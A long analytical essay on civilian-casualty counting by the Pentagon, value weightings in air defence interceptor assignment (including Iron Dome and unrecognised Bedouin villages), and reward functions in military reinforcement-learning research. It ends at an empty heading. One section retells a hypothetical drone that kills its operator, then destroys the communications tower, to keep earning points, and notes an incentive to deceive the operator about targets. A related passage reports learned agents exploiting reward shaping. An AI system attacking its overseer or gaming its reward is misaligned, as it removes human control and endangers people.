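The Pentagon acknowledged killing 153 civilians and injuring 243 in 2025, compared with two killed and two injured in 2024. All the 2025 casualties came from three air strikes in Yemen that April, during a campaign against the Houthi movement. A strike on the port of Ras Isa killed 80 civilians, one near Saada killed 68, and one in the capital, Sanaa, killed five. The Saada strike hit a migrant detention centre, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026). The Pentagon's description of that strike swaps the figures for killed and injured, which would reduce the total killed to 132, but its table and overall total both use 68 killed.

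Independent counts for the same campaign are higher. Mwatana for Human Rights' *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026) covers this campaign and earlier US strikes, drawing on site visits and 59 interviews. The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026) includes the Yemen Data Project's figures.

| Count | Civilians killed | Civilians injured | Official deaths as a share of this count |
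|---|---|---|---|
| Department of War | 153 | 243 | 100% |
| Mwatana for Human Rights | 208 | 341 | 74% |
| Yemen Data Project | 238 | 467 | 64% |

If the independent counts are right, the official count omits between 26% and 36% of the deaths. The Pentagon argues that outside groups lack its intelligence and operational data. This information helps establish whether a US weapon hit a particular building, but is less useful for establishing who was inside. US investigators did not visit the sites or interview witnesses for any of the three strikes, because the area was contested.

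Much of the gap may come from unfinished assessments rather than disagreement. In February 2026, Centcom was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen, and an incident adds no deaths to the official total until Centcom reaches a decision on it. If those incidents killed about four people each on average, the official total would match Mwatana's count. At about six each, it would match the Yemen Data Project's.

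Decisions about whether to record a death can take years. The same annual report adds nine civilian deaths from 2018, eight in an operation in Iraq and one in an air strike in Somalia. US Africa Command had already acknowledged that the Somalia strike killed a woman and a child. After civil society groups supplied more information, a new review of the footage and interviews found that a teenage boy had also died. A 2021 inspector general's evaluation found that Centcom's casualty reports might contain "errors and omissions" because its units followed the rules inconsistently. None of these reviews gives an overall rate of missed deaths, and the Yemen comparison may not apply to other wars.

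### Deaths excluded by classification

In 2025, US forces also killed more than 120 people in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to The Intercept. Including them would raise the year's total from 153 to more than 270. The Pentagon knows about these deaths but counts none of them as civilian casualties. The administration calls the dead "narcoterrorists", while Human Rights Watch calls the killings extrajudicial executions. The Intercept reports that a senior Joint Staff officer said in a classified briefing that some of those killed in the first strike may have been victims of human trafficking.

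This dispute is about the victims' status, so better detection of deaths would not settle it. The dispute also affects what a system could learn, because one trained on the official data would have no examples of a boat strike that might have been a mistake.

### The backlog from Iran

The 2025 count ends before the war in Iran that began in February 2026. In May, Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told senators that there was one active civilian casualty investigation after 13,629 munitions had been used. Airwars had recorded reports of civilian harm on every day from the start of the war to the first ceasefire in April, according to The Intercept. In another report, The Intercept (2026) wrote that Cooper said US forces had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, and noted that the abandoned database could have helped them do so. The single investigation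 is therefore not evidence that only one strike harmed civilians.

Centcom completed three assessments in the nine months after the Yemen campaign ended. At that pace, assessing 200 incidents in Iran would take 50 years. The work could go faster, since assessors can handle several cases at once, but one specialist cannot investigate hundreds of strikes quickly.

A study that the Center commissioned from the Institute for Defense Analyses suggests that in large wars, investigators may need to estimate harm broadly instead of investigating every incident separately. They could do this by drawing a random sample. If they examined 200 of 10,000 strikes and found 60 civilian deaths, they would estimate about 3,000 deaths overall, with a margin of error. The sample would include strikes that nobody had complained about, which the current procedure can easily miss. The results could be used to correct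 a casualty model, but most of the dead would remain unidentified and most families would not get an answer.

### Payments after a death

The US military can make an *ex gratia* payment, which is voluntary and admits no fault, when it kills a civilian or damages civilian property. Congress authorised these payments in its defence act for the 2020 fiscal year, and commanders decide whether one is appropriate. The Department of War describes them as expressions of condolence or goodwill that can support the mission. Their purpose is not to compensate the family. The department decided that payments were "not appropriate" for any of the three Yemen strikes, which killed 153 people, and it published no reason.

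The family of a US service member who dies on duty has much firmer rights. Federal law entitles it to a death gratuity, a fixed sum meant to help survivors with immediate costs. Most members also have government-sponsored life insurance, which pays out according to the cover they chose. Both are owed whether or not a commander thinks paying them would help the mission.

The difference in payments shows that soldiers' families have a claim on the state that foreign civilians' families lack, but it is weak evidence of how much the state values either life. Suppose a soldier's family receives a $100,000 gratuity and $400,000 in insurance, and a civilian's family receives $5,000, a ratio of 100 to 1. If the soldier had declined the insurance, the ratio would be 20 to 1, although nobody's opinion of either life would have changed. In Yemen, where the civilian payment was zero, inferring value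 from payments would imply that the state placed no value on civilian lives.

Spending to prevent deaths is better evidence of how much leaders value a life, as in Carlson's 1963 study of an ejection capsule. Officials told Rose and Allam that all the Pentagon's civilian-protection work cost around $80 million before the cuts. If leaders believed that this would prevent 80 civilian deaths a year, ending it to save the money would imply that they valued each life at less than $1 million, and at less still if they counted the military benefits that commanders described. But the Army's leadership called the programme redundant, and closing a programme that you expect to save nobody doesn't show how much you value a civilian's life. Centcom had told Hegseth that the cuts would lead to more mistaken targets, but none of the published advice estimates how many people those mistakes would kill.

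## How air defence systems rank what they protect

Air defence also uses limited resources to prevent deaths, and the scarcest are often interceptors, the missiles that shoot down incoming missiles. An interceptor fired to protect one place cannot protect another. Choosing which interceptors to fire at which threats is called the weapon-target assignment problem, which operations researchers have studied since the 1950s.

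### Valuing missiles or valuing places

Hosein and Athans (1990), in *Preferential Defense Strategies. Part I*, describe the two standard forms of the problem. One puts a value on each incoming missile and minimises the total value of those expected to get through:

Minimise Σ_i v_i × Π_j (1 − p_ij)^(x_ij)

Here v_i is the value assigned to missile i, and p_ij is the probability that interceptor j destroys it. The variable x_ij is 1 if the defender fires interceptor j at missile i and 0 otherwise, and each interceptor can be fired at only one missile. Σ is the sum over all missiles, and Π is the product over all interceptors. The product is the chance that missile i gets past everything fired at it. The formula accounts for places on the ground only through v_i, which can reflect where the missile is probably heading.

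The other form values the places themselves, which the literature calls assets, and maximises the total value expected to survive:

Maximise Σ_k w_k × Π_(i in G_k) [1 − π_i × Π_j (1 − p_ij)^(x_ij)]

The value of asset k is w_k, G_k is the set of missiles heading for it, and π_i is the probability that missile i destroys the asset if nothing stops it. The square brackets contain the chance that the asset survives missile i. Multiplying these chances together gives the chance that it survives all the missiles in G_k.

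### Two interceptors, a base and a town

Suppose one missile is heading for a military base and another for a town. The defender has two interceptors, each with an 80% chance of stopping a missile, and any missile that gets through destroys what it hits. With one missile per place, the two formulas lead to the same choice. The table shows the expected surviving value of each plan.

| Value of base | Value of town | Both interceptors for the base | One for each | Both for the town | Best plan |
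|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 1.6 | 0.96 | One for each |
| 10 | 1 | 9.6 | 8.8 | 0.96 | Both for the base |
| 1 | 10 | 0.96 | 8.8 | 9.6 | Both for the town |
| 1 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.8 | 0 | Both for the base |

A second interceptor for the base helps only if the first one misses, so it raises the base's chance of survival from 80% to 96%. Firing it at the missile heading for the town would raise the town's chance from zero to 80%. The town therefore loses its interceptor only if the base is worth more than five times as much as the town. If interceptors succeeded 90% of the time, the base would have to be worth more than ten times as much.

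If the formula values a town at zero, the defender will never use an interceptor to protect it when that interceptor could help the base even slightly. If the formula also penalises each interceptor used, the defender will let a missile aimed at the town through even with interceptors to spare.

These values imply a weighting of lives. Suppose the missiles would kill 10 soldiers at the base and 20 civilians in the town. If these deaths were all that mattered, valuing the base at 10 and the town at 1 would count a soldier's life as worth 20 civilian lives. But the base may house the radar that guides the remaining interceptors. Someone who counts every life equally could still choose those values if losing the base would lead to 190 further deaths.

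The choice of formula matters more when several missiles are heading for the same place. Suppose the base is worth 1 and has one missile coming, while the town is worth 1.2 and has two. Under the asset formula, stopping only one of the town's missiles achieves nothing, because the other destroys the town. Firing one interceptor at each saves the town 64% of the time, for an expected value of 0.77. Firing both interceptors at the base's missile yields 0.96, so the town is left undefended even though it is worth more. Hosein and Athans call this a preferential defence, in which the defender abandons some assets to protect others well.

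That reasoning suits a radar, which one hit can disable, but it suits a town badly, because stopping one of two missiles saves the people where that missile would have landed. If the designer lists the town as two neighbourhoods worth 0.6 each, with a missile heading for each, the best plan is to use one interceptor to defend the base and one to defend a neighbourhood. The town then gets some protection, although its total value hasn't changed.

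Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, offers two ways to rely less on assigned values. The first is to require a minimum chance of stopping each missile. In the two-missile case, a minimum of 75% means one interceptor for each place, whatever their values. The second, for cases where relative values are hard to estimate, is to maximise the probability of stopping every missile. This avoids ranking the base and the town, but it treats a missile heading for a hospital like one heading for a warehouse. It also gives no guidance when missiles outnumber interceptors, because every plan then has zero chance of stopping them all.

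### Where the values come from

Computing a good assignment is no longer the main difficulty in small cases. Norkin's method solved an example with 14 targets and 65 weapons in about 0.2 seconds on a laptop, but someone still has to supply the values used in the formula.

*Multi-Objective Cost Function for Mid-Course Target Assignment in Air-Defense Cooperative Guidance* (Ostermann, Autenrieb and Schwarz, 2025), from the German Aerospace Center, describes a method for reassigning interceptors in flight. Each asset, such as a radar, a command centre or critical infrastructure, gets a value above 0 and up to 1. For each pairing of an interceptor with a missile, the program estimates the area where they could meet and divides each asset's distance from that area by the asset's value. The asset with the lowest score counts as the most critical, and the program tries to keep the interception away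 from it. For example, a base 10 kilometres away with a value of 1 scores 10, while a town 4 kilometres away with a value of 0.3 scores 13.3, so the program would try to keep the interception away from the base and ignore the nearer town. The program combines three aims, which are distance from assets, time to interception and the interceptor's final speed. Ostermann and colleagues set the weights on these aims by hand, as a first engineering approach.

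Other researchers use placeholder values. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) has three protected zones worth 2, 5 and 10. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025) reports tests on data from 80 real cities, but with randomly assigned values. Such numbers are adequate for comparing algorithms, but they aren't evidence of how any army ranks its bases and towns.

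### Iron Dome and the villages of the Negev

Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts short-range rockets, ranks people above open ground. Its radar tracks each rocket, its computer predicts the point of impact, and the crew normally holds fire if that point is on open ground. This saves interceptors for rockets that would hit people, but someone has to decide which ground counts as open.

About 100,000 Bedouin citizens of Israel live in 35 villages in the Negev desert that the state does not recognise. New Lines Magazine's *Unrecognized and Unprotected* says that Israeli media repeatedly reported before October 2023 that Iron Dome and other systems treated these villages as open areas to avoid wasting interceptors. The Negev Coexistence Forum, a campaign group, says in *Civil Defense Infrastructure Disparities in Bedouin Communities in the Negev* (March 2026) that interception systems "often"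 classify the areas this way. The villages also lack sirens and have few shelters, and the authorities have demolished some shelters that residents built themselves.

The dispute reached Israel's High Court in 2014. According to the Negev Coexistence Forum, a rocket severely injured two sisters, aged 10 and 13, in an unrecognised village on 14 July, and residents and rights groups petitioned for protection two days later. *Providing Protection for Bedouin Villages in the Negev is Not a Priority* (2014), by the Association for Civil Rights in Israel, reports that state officials said at the hearing that the villages were a low priority because relatively few rockets fell there, and advised residents to lie on the ground. The officials refused to say whether Iron Dome covered the villages.

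On 19 July, while the petition was pending, a rocket killed a 32-year-old Bedouin man, Auda al-Wadj, and injured four of his relatives. The court rejected the petition the next day. According to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court rejects petition demanding bomb shelters in southern Beduin villages*, it accepted that limited resources and a lower level of threat, not discrimination, explained the lack of protection. The judges said they had no data on how the army used Iron Dome, but they believed it worked "without giving any weight to the appearance or non-appearance of settlements on maps", in a passage quoted by the Negev Coexistence Forum.

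A low rate of rocket fire can justify putting shelters and Iron Dome batteries elsewhere first. It is a poor reason to ignore a rocket already heading for a village within a battery's range, because by then the computer has predicted where it will land. The villages' scattered layout is a better reason, since a rocket landing there will usually have fewer people near it. But shelters can offset that difference. Suppose a town is ten times as densely populated as a village without shelters, and nine in ten of the town's residents reach a shelter. A rocket then endangers the same number of unsheltered people in either place, so a designer who ranked places by expected deaths would value the two almost equally. Ranking by population density would make the town ten times as important, and listing the village as open ground would give it no value.

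The official position has since changed. At a later hearing, the state said it was willing in principle to place shelters in Bedouin villages, including some unrecognised ones, according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court to state*. After the war in Gaza began in October 2023, government spokesmen said that air defences now protected the whole region. By then, direct hits had killed seven Bedouin residents, six of them children, according to a report that November by the Negev Coexistence Forum (2023).

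Residents petitioned again in August 2024, arguing that they still lacked Iron Dome coverage. The High Court rejected the petition in January 2025 because it accepted that the state was already working to reduce the gaps, according to ACRI's *Lack of Protection in Unrecognized Villages* (2025). After the 12-day war with Iran that June, The Independent found families sheltering in buried steel containers and trucks.

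The 2026 war with Iran left it unclear whether air defences covered the unrecognised villages. Nati Yefet, a spokesperson for the villages' regional council, told New Lines Magazine that residents saw serious attempts at interception only around the Nevatim airbase and the city of Beersheba. The army did not answer the magazine's questions. The council estimated that the villages had about 400 shelters, many of them improvised, and needed around 15,000.

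Press reports and the Forum's accounts reasonably support the claim that Iron Dome once excluded the unrecognised villages. No one outside the military knows whether it still does. An interception above a village is weak evidence that the system protects it, because the missile may have been heading somewhere else. The army could answer the question by publishing how often it tries to intercept missiles heading for homes, with separate figures for recognised towns and unrecognised villages.

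### Who lives under an interception

Interceptions can injure people. NPR (2024) reported that falling debris from the Iranian attack of 13 April 2024 left Amina al-Hassouni, a seven-year-old girl in the unrecognised village of al-Fura, in a coma. On 24 March 2026 a large fragment of an intercepted Iranian missile came through the roof of a doctor's home in al-Sara and broke his leg in two places. Both standard formulas count only missiles that get through, so they would score a successful interception over al-Sara as harmless.

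Debris matters most when the defender can choose where to intercept. Suppose a missile is heading for a base, where it would kill 0.5 soldiers on average. Intercepting it early, over a village, works 90% of the time, but the debris kills 0.1 villagers on average. Waiting until the missile is over empty desert cuts the chance of success to 80%. A formula that leaves out debris always chooses the early interception, because it is more likely to succeed. On average, the early interception spares 0.05 soldiers and kills 0.1 villagers, so it is better only if a soldier's life counts more than twice as much as a villager's. If the missile would kill more than one soldier on average, the early interception is better even when their lives count equally.

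A designer could correct this by adding a term to the first formula:

Minimise Σ_i v_i × Π_j (1 − p_ij)^(x_ij) + c × Σ_i Σ_j h_ij × x_ij

Here h_ij is the number of people the debris is expected to kill if interceptor j engages missile i, and c is the weight on each of those deaths. Estimating h_ij requires a map of where people live, so this term would also leave out the people of any village missing from the map.

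Engineers at the US Army's Picatinny Arsenal have worked on related calculations. *Quick Collateral Damage Estimation Based on Weapons Assigned to Targets* (Bogdanowicz and Patel, 2015) gives a method for calculating the probability that an already chosen assignment will kill a given number of friendly or neutral people or objects, based on their locations and the weapons' lethality. *Effect-based weapon-target assignment with minimised collateral damage* (Bogdanowicz, Tolano and Patel, 2016) presents an algorithm that chooses the assignment. It achieves a required level of damage to each target while minimising both collateral damage and firepower beyond what the task needs. Because the required damage comes first, the algorithm cannot accept a lower chance of destroying a target to spare bystanders, as a weighted formula could.

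*Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) credits advanced assignment algorithms with minimising collateral damage, but its objective adds up only the value of surviving targets and the cost of the weapons used. Wasting fewer shots may reduce debris, but if two interceptors cost the same and are equally likely to succeed, the objective gives no reason to choose the one whose debris would fall on empty land. None of the three aims in Ostermann and colleagues' method covers harm to bystanders either.

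### Friendly aircraft in 2003

Both standard formulas also assume that everything on the list of threats is hostile. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air and missile defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March one battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April another shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

A British military inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile, a weapon that homes in on air defence radars. The criteria for that classification were too broad, and the aircraft's identification signal was probably not working. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired, believing they were defending themselves. Measures meant to protect soldiers on the ground therefore killed airmen on the same side. Such a false alarm was unusually likely because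 Iraq's air force did not fly during the invasion, while coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties.

In the assignment formula, a friendly aircraft misclassified as a missile has a positive threat value, so shooting it down improves the score. Listing friendly aircraft as assets would not be enough, because the program would still have to recognise them. Penalising shots according to the estimated probability that the target is friendly would help more, provided the estimate accounted for how few hostile aircraft were flying.

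Friendly aircraft also endangered Patriot crews. On 24 March, the day after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, and the pilot fired an anti-radar missile at it. The missile damaged the radar but injured nobody.

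## Reward functions and limits in combat AI

Air defence programs calculate the best use of interceptors from values that people supply. Programs that command units in simulated battles often learn by trial and error instead, using reinforcement learning. The program tries actions in a simulation, and a reward function adds points for some results and deducts them for others. Over thousands or millions of attempts, the program adjusts its policy, the rule that turns what it observes into an action, to raise its expected total. Designers usually discount later points. With a common discount factor of 0.99 per step, a point 100 steps away counts as 0.37 points now. A result that neither earns nor loses points has no effect on what the program learns, even if it would be terrible in a real war.

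### Ten points for a platoon

The US Army Research Laboratory has run much of its work on AI commanders in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. In its TigerClaw scenario, which Army experts designed, a blue armoured force must cross a dry riverbed and defeat the red force defending it. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues, 2023) gives the reward function. The blue side gains 10 points for each red unit it destroys and for each of its own units that crosses the riverbed. It loses 10 for each of its units that the enemy destroys or that retreats back across the riverbed.

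The units are platoons, and a tank platoon counts the same as an infantry platoon, regardless of how many soldiers are in each. Losing one platoon while destroying one enemy platoon scores zero. Getting a platoon across the riverbed and then losing it also scores zero, because the points for crossing offset the loss. If a platoon faces certain destruction on the far bank, its side loses 10 points whether it stays or retreats. Saving the survivors therefore doesn't improve the score unless they could earn points later, and staying scores higher if the platoon might destroy one more enemy unit before it is destroyed.

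Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, gave the same battle to OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo. The model received the mission, the terrain, a list of units and excerpts from military doctrine, and wrote a plan within seconds. They measured success by the total score, friendly units lost and enemy units destroyed, and ran 50 simulated battles for each version of the system.

Even without human advice, the text-only version had a higher average score than every earlier AI method. After two rounds of advice, the best version came within 3.4% of a human expert's score. But the system lost more friendly units than the earlier methods did. Goecks and Waytowich say this is because it gave one order at the start, while the others could adjust during the battle. It destroyed about as many enemy units as the earlier methods, so its higher score presumably came from the points for crossing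 the river. The human expert lost the fewest units and destroyed the most.

The battle contains only 16 friendly and 17 hostile units. The model's instructions require plans to "balance cost and risk with advantage gained", but don't mention civilians. Both commands listed in the instructions are forms of attack, so the model has no command for holding fire.

### Cities without residents

In Atlatl, a wargame from the US Naval Postgraduate School, two sides move units across a board of hexagons, some of them urban. In *Localized Observation Abstraction Using Piecewise Linear Spatial Decay for Reinforcement Learning*, Black and Darken (2024) give a side 24 points per phase for each urban hexagon it controls and one point for each point of damage it does to the enemy. Destroying a full-strength unit earns 100 points, slightly more than controlling an urban hexagon for four phases. Urban hexagons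 have no inhabitants, so an attack on a unit inside one scores the same as an attack in open country.

Black and Darken train their program on a modified score:

Reward = max(change in score, 0) × (current own strength ÷ original own strength) + final bonus

The reward is zero for any step in which the score falls, no matter by how much. A side's own losses matter mainly because they reduce its later gains. For example, a side that has lost half its strength earns 12 points instead of 24 for a phase in control of a city. Losses near the end of the game would therefore barely reduce its total reward. Black and Darken added a final bonus of 25 points, which they found discouraged units from moving into the enemy's range on the last turn.

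### Air combat

*Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025), a Swiss project with a co-author from the government's defence procurement agency, divides a dogfight between several policies. An attack policy flies the aircraft and earns 1 to 10 points for a kill, with the most for shooting from directly behind. It loses 5 points if its own aircraft crashes or is destroyed by the enemy, and 0.1 points for each shot it fires. A commander policy decides when to attack. It earns 1 to 5 points for a kill and also loses 5 if its own aircraft is lost.

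Suppose an attack from behind is certain to end with one of the two aircraft destroyed, while breaking off scores zero. Ignoring the small penalty for shots, attacking has a positive average reward for the attack policy if the chance of winning is above one-third, and for the commander policy if it is above one-half. Two parts of one system therefore put different weights on losing the same aircraft.

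Another air combat environment, *Light Aircraft Game* (2025), awards 200 points for a kill and deducts 200 for being shot down. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Dogfight* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) trains a program to fly a drone against another drone. It awards 800 points for a missile hit and deducts 6 for a launch, but deducts nothing if the program loses its own drone. The program learned to ram its opponent as well as shoot it, although ramming earned no points. A likely reason is that the program loses points at every step for being far away or badly aimed, and bringing down the opponent ends the episode, which stops the deductions.

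### The newer systems

The Army's more recent work uses similar weights. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point that would let the leader of a small unit rehearse a mission in simulation, or ask a program for a better plan, within six hours on a single desktop computer. In the test mission, a squad of about ten soldiers has to destroy an enemy squad of the same size in a mock village at a training centre in California. The reward function adds 0.45 points for each enemy killed and subtracts 0.50 for each friendly soldier lost. It adds another 5 points if the whole enemy squad is destroyed and subtracts another 5 if the whole friendly squad is lost.

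Individually, a friendly soldier counts 1.11 times as much as an enemy. But with the bonus for victory, an attack that kills all ten enemies and loses nine of ten friendly soldiers scores +5, while staying out of the fight scores zero.

Four of the five versions that Corbett trained killed nobody. Corbett thinks they settled too early on a poor strategy. They may have learned to approach the enemy slowly, collecting a small reward that was meant to guide the squad towards the fight. The squad earns 0.002 points for every decision that brings it closer to the enemy, and an episode allows 5,000 decisions, so a slow approach can earn up to 10 points. Killing the entire enemy squad without loss earns 9.5. One version averaged 8.2 points with no kills, and approaching the enemy was the only thing on its list of rewards that could have earned those points.

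Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, score military plans in 50 synthetic scenarios, including urban stability operations and humanitarian evacuation. Each plan's score is 0.5 × effectiveness − 0.3 × cost − 0.2 × risk. "Risk" could in principle include danger to civilians, but the weight of 0.2 would then cover civilians and soldiers together. During development, they found that their setting for how a scenario was framed had no effect on the plans, because the program stored it but never used it. Similarly, labelling a scenario humanitarian doesn't protect anyone unless the planner or the score uses the label.

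*BVR Sim* (2026), an open simulator of air combat, has reward terms for missiles, evasion, survival and victory, but none for people on the ground. Setting a term's weight to zero also turns off its calculation, so a harm with no weight would not appear in the results. Researchers tested the policy in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) in real flights as well as in simulation. The seven weighted terms in the policy's reward function favour reaching the target and keeping it in the camera's view, and penalise rough or unsafe flying, so an interception above a crowd would score the same as one above an empty field.

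| Environment | Described by | Enemy loss | Own loss | Own loss ÷ enemy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TigerClaw, per platoon | Dabholkar and colleagues | +10 | −10 | 1 |
| AGAMOTTO, per soldier | Corbett | +0.45 | −0.50 | 1.11 |
| Atlatl game score, per point of damage | Black and Darken | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| Dogfight, attack policy | Selmonaj and colleagues | +1 to +10 | −5 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Dogfight, commander policy | Selmonaj and colleagues | +1 to +5 | −5 | 1 to 5 |
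| Light Aircraft Game | *Light Aircraft Game* | +200 | −200 | 1 |
| Drone dogfight | Li and colleagues | +800 | 0 | 0 |

All of these reward enemy losses, as Ukraine's points scheme does. None has a term for civilians. The ground battles contain only the two opposing forces, and the dogfights contain only aircraft.

### What would have to be added

These are research environments, and a term missing from their reward functions does not show that a fielded weapon lacks it. Their builders mostly wanted to find out whether a program could learn to manoeuvre at all. A battle between armoured platoons at a riverbed might also involve few civilians. An army that adopted such a planner could still send its plans through collateral damage estimation, legal review and a commander's approval.

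That defence is less convincing for a squad attack in a village. Later checks also can't fully make up for what a program never learned. If all five plans it proposes go through occupied houses, a lawyer can reject them, but the program may not be able to produce one that goes around.

Deducting 1,000 points for each civilian death in TigerClaw would not change any decision, because the scenario has no civilians. The designer would first have to add civilians who shelter, flee, come back for their relatives and can be hurt by weapons. The program would also need a way to detect them that makes realistic mistakes. Corbett's squad observes only its own position and that of its objective, so it could at best learn to avoid places where civilians had usually been in training. The program would also need alternatives to attacking, such as waiting, looking again or using a smaller weapon.

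Some civil simulations routinely include casualties. *Brittle by Design* (2026) trains a program to coordinate the response to a wildfire and scores it on burnt area, the cost of that damage, emissions and casualties. Each term is divided by the worst possible result for the region and given a weight of 0.25. This division makes the value of a life depend on the size of the population. One death lowers the score by 0.000025 in a region of 10,000 people and by 0.0025 in a region of 100. A military designer who copied the formula would make each death in a city count for far less than a death in a hamlet.

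### The drone that turned on its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a hypothetical drone that killed its own operator. He described it as a simulation that had been run, but later said that he had misspoken and that it was a thought experiment. The Air Force also denied having run such a simulation. The story still illustrates what can happen when a reward function has no term for harm to the operator.

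In the story, a drone earns points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites, but a human operator sometimes forbids a strike. The drone kills the operator to get the points. Its designers then add a penalty for killing the operator, and the drone destroys the communications tower that carries the operator's orders.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of ten sites is worth 10 points and the operator forbids three of the strikes. The program scores 70 points if it obeys and 100 if it removes the operator. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator cuts that 100 to 50, so obeying scores higher. But destroying the tower carries no penalty, so the program can still score 100 that way. The designers could penalise that too, but the program may then find a third way to get the extra points.

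A better fix is to award points only for strikes that the operator has approved. This removes the incentive to silence the operator by cutting the link, but creates a weaker incentive to win approval, for instance by presenting doubtful targets as certain. The thought experiment also assumes that the simulation includes an operator and a tower that the drone can attack. TigerClaw has neither, so a program trained on it could not learn to attack them.

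### A price for each death

The simplest way to make a program account for civilian deaths is to subtract a fixed penalty for each expected death. At a penalty of 3 points per death, a strike worth 10 points that is expected to kill 3 civilians scores 10 − 9 = 1, so the program carries it out. At 4 points per death, the strike scores −2 and the program rejects it. The break-even penalty is about 3.33 points.

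The penalty's effect depends on the other points. If a commander doubles the target's value to 20 points, the strike scores 8 even at a penalty of 4, and the program carries it out. This halves the weight on civilians relative to the mission without changing the civilian penalty. Ukraine's officials similarly doubled the points for killing an infantryman, for reasons unrelated to civilians.

It is also hard to predict how much harm a given penalty will allow. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025), in *HASARD*, tested this with tasks built on the video game Doom. In one task, Collateral Damage, the program stands still with a rocket launcher and has to hit fast, distant enemies without harming neutral characters nearby. The researchers set a limit of 5 on average harm per episode and compared several training methods at three levels of difficulty. The table shows average reward, then average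 harm.

| Level | Harm ignored | Fixed penalty | Penalty adjusted to meet the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.6 and 41.1 | 68.7 and 24.0 | 29.1 and 5.6 |
| 2 | 53.6 and 61.1 | 21.9 and 8.2 | 18.9 and 5.6 |
| 3 | 34.9 and 84.4 | 3.9 and 1.4 | 12.2 and 5.3 |

Under the fixed penalty, harm was almost five times the limit on the easiest level. On the hardest, it was about a quarter of the limit, but the program achieved very little. A designer who had tuned the penalty on one level would have got a program that caused too much harm or achieved too little on another. Choosing a penalty in advance would be at least as hard in war, although Doom's characters are not a model of civilians there.

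### The price that a limit implies

A designer can instead fix the total harm and let the program find the penalty. Suppose a planner can choose any of four strikes:

| Strike | Value | Expected civilian deaths | Value per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| X | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Y | 10 | 3 | 3.33 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 1 |

With a limit of 3 expected deaths, the best choice is W and X. A planner with no limit but a penalty of between 3.33 and 6 points per death would choose the same two. This penalty, called the Lagrange multiplier, measures the mission value lost for each death the limit prevents. Raising the limit to 6 adds strike Y and lowers the multiplier to between 1 and 3.33. With a limit of 12, all four strikes fit and the multiplier is zero, so the planner has no reason to choose a less harmful method for any of them.

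In symbols, the program maximises

Σ_i v_i × x_i − λ × (Σ_i c_i × x_i − L)

where v_i is the value of strike i, c_i its expected civilian deaths, L the limit and λ the multiplier. The variable x_i is 1 if the program carries out the strike and 0 if it doesn't.

The training program finds λ by repeated correction. Suppose λ starts at 3. Strikes W, X and Y then all have positive scores, and their expected toll is 6, which is 3 over the limit of 3. If the program raises λ by half of the excess, to 4.5, strike Y drops out and the toll falls to exactly 3. If the toll had been below the limit, the program would have lowered λ. An auditor of the finished system could tell from the final λ how many mission points a civilian's life was worth under the limit.

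In the Doom task, this method came much closer to the limit than the fixed penalty did, but it exceeded it slightly on every level. Tomilin and colleagues report that the constant adjustment caused fluctuations. A refined version kept the average harm between 4.97 and 5.12 and earned more reward. The limit still applied to an average, so the harm in a single episode could be far higher.

When an army trains a program under a limit on civilian deaths and then freezes it, the program keeps the behaviour it learned, but the training no longer enforces the limit. If more civilians live near the targets than in the simulation, the same behaviour will kill more of them. A person or system outside the program therefore has to keep counting the deaths and be able to stop the program.

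Some combat research already trains agents under a constraint on casualties, but only those on their own side. *Tackling Uncertainties in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Integration of Agent Termination Dynamics* (2025) does this in StarCraft II battles in which the goal is to win while losing as few allied units as possible. The same technique could cover civilian casualties if the simulation included civilians.

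Penalties and limits both depend on the estimate of harm, and learning makes errors in that estimate more dangerous. A program that practises millions of times in a simulation that leaves out people indoors may learn to favour targets inside buildings, because strikes there appear to harm no civilians. One precaution is to base the penalty on a pessimistic estimate. If planners expect a strike to kill 3 civilians and are 95% sure that it will kill no more than 6, the program could count 6 deaths. It would then reject some lawful and worthwhile strikes.

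### When any risk outranks any gain

If civilians have strict priority, designers don't have to decide how much civilian harm a mission gain would justify. No single score can express strict priority, so the program has to work in stages. It first finds the options with the least civilian harm, then chooses the best of those for the mission.

The program therefore holds fire whenever an attack carries any risk to civilians. Simulated estimates also very rarely tie, so a program that compares 1.0001 expected civilian deaths with 1.0000 will choose the second option even if it loses ten more soldiers, although the difference may be only noise.

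Designers can loosen a strict priority rule by ignoring risks below some level, such as one civilian death per 10,000 strikes. But 10,000 strikes just below that level would still kill almost one civilian on average, even though each strike would count as harmless. Someone also has to decide how much risk to ignore, which is the judgement that strict priority was supposed to avoid.

Holding fire isn't always the safest choice for civilians. If an enemy launcher is about to fire on a town, destroying it may kill one person nearby and save fifty. A program that counts only the deaths it causes will let the launcher fire. If it counts every death it could prevent, giving civilian lives strict priority may require an attack, even if the attacking side were certain to lose a whole platoon.

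### Arkin's ethical governor

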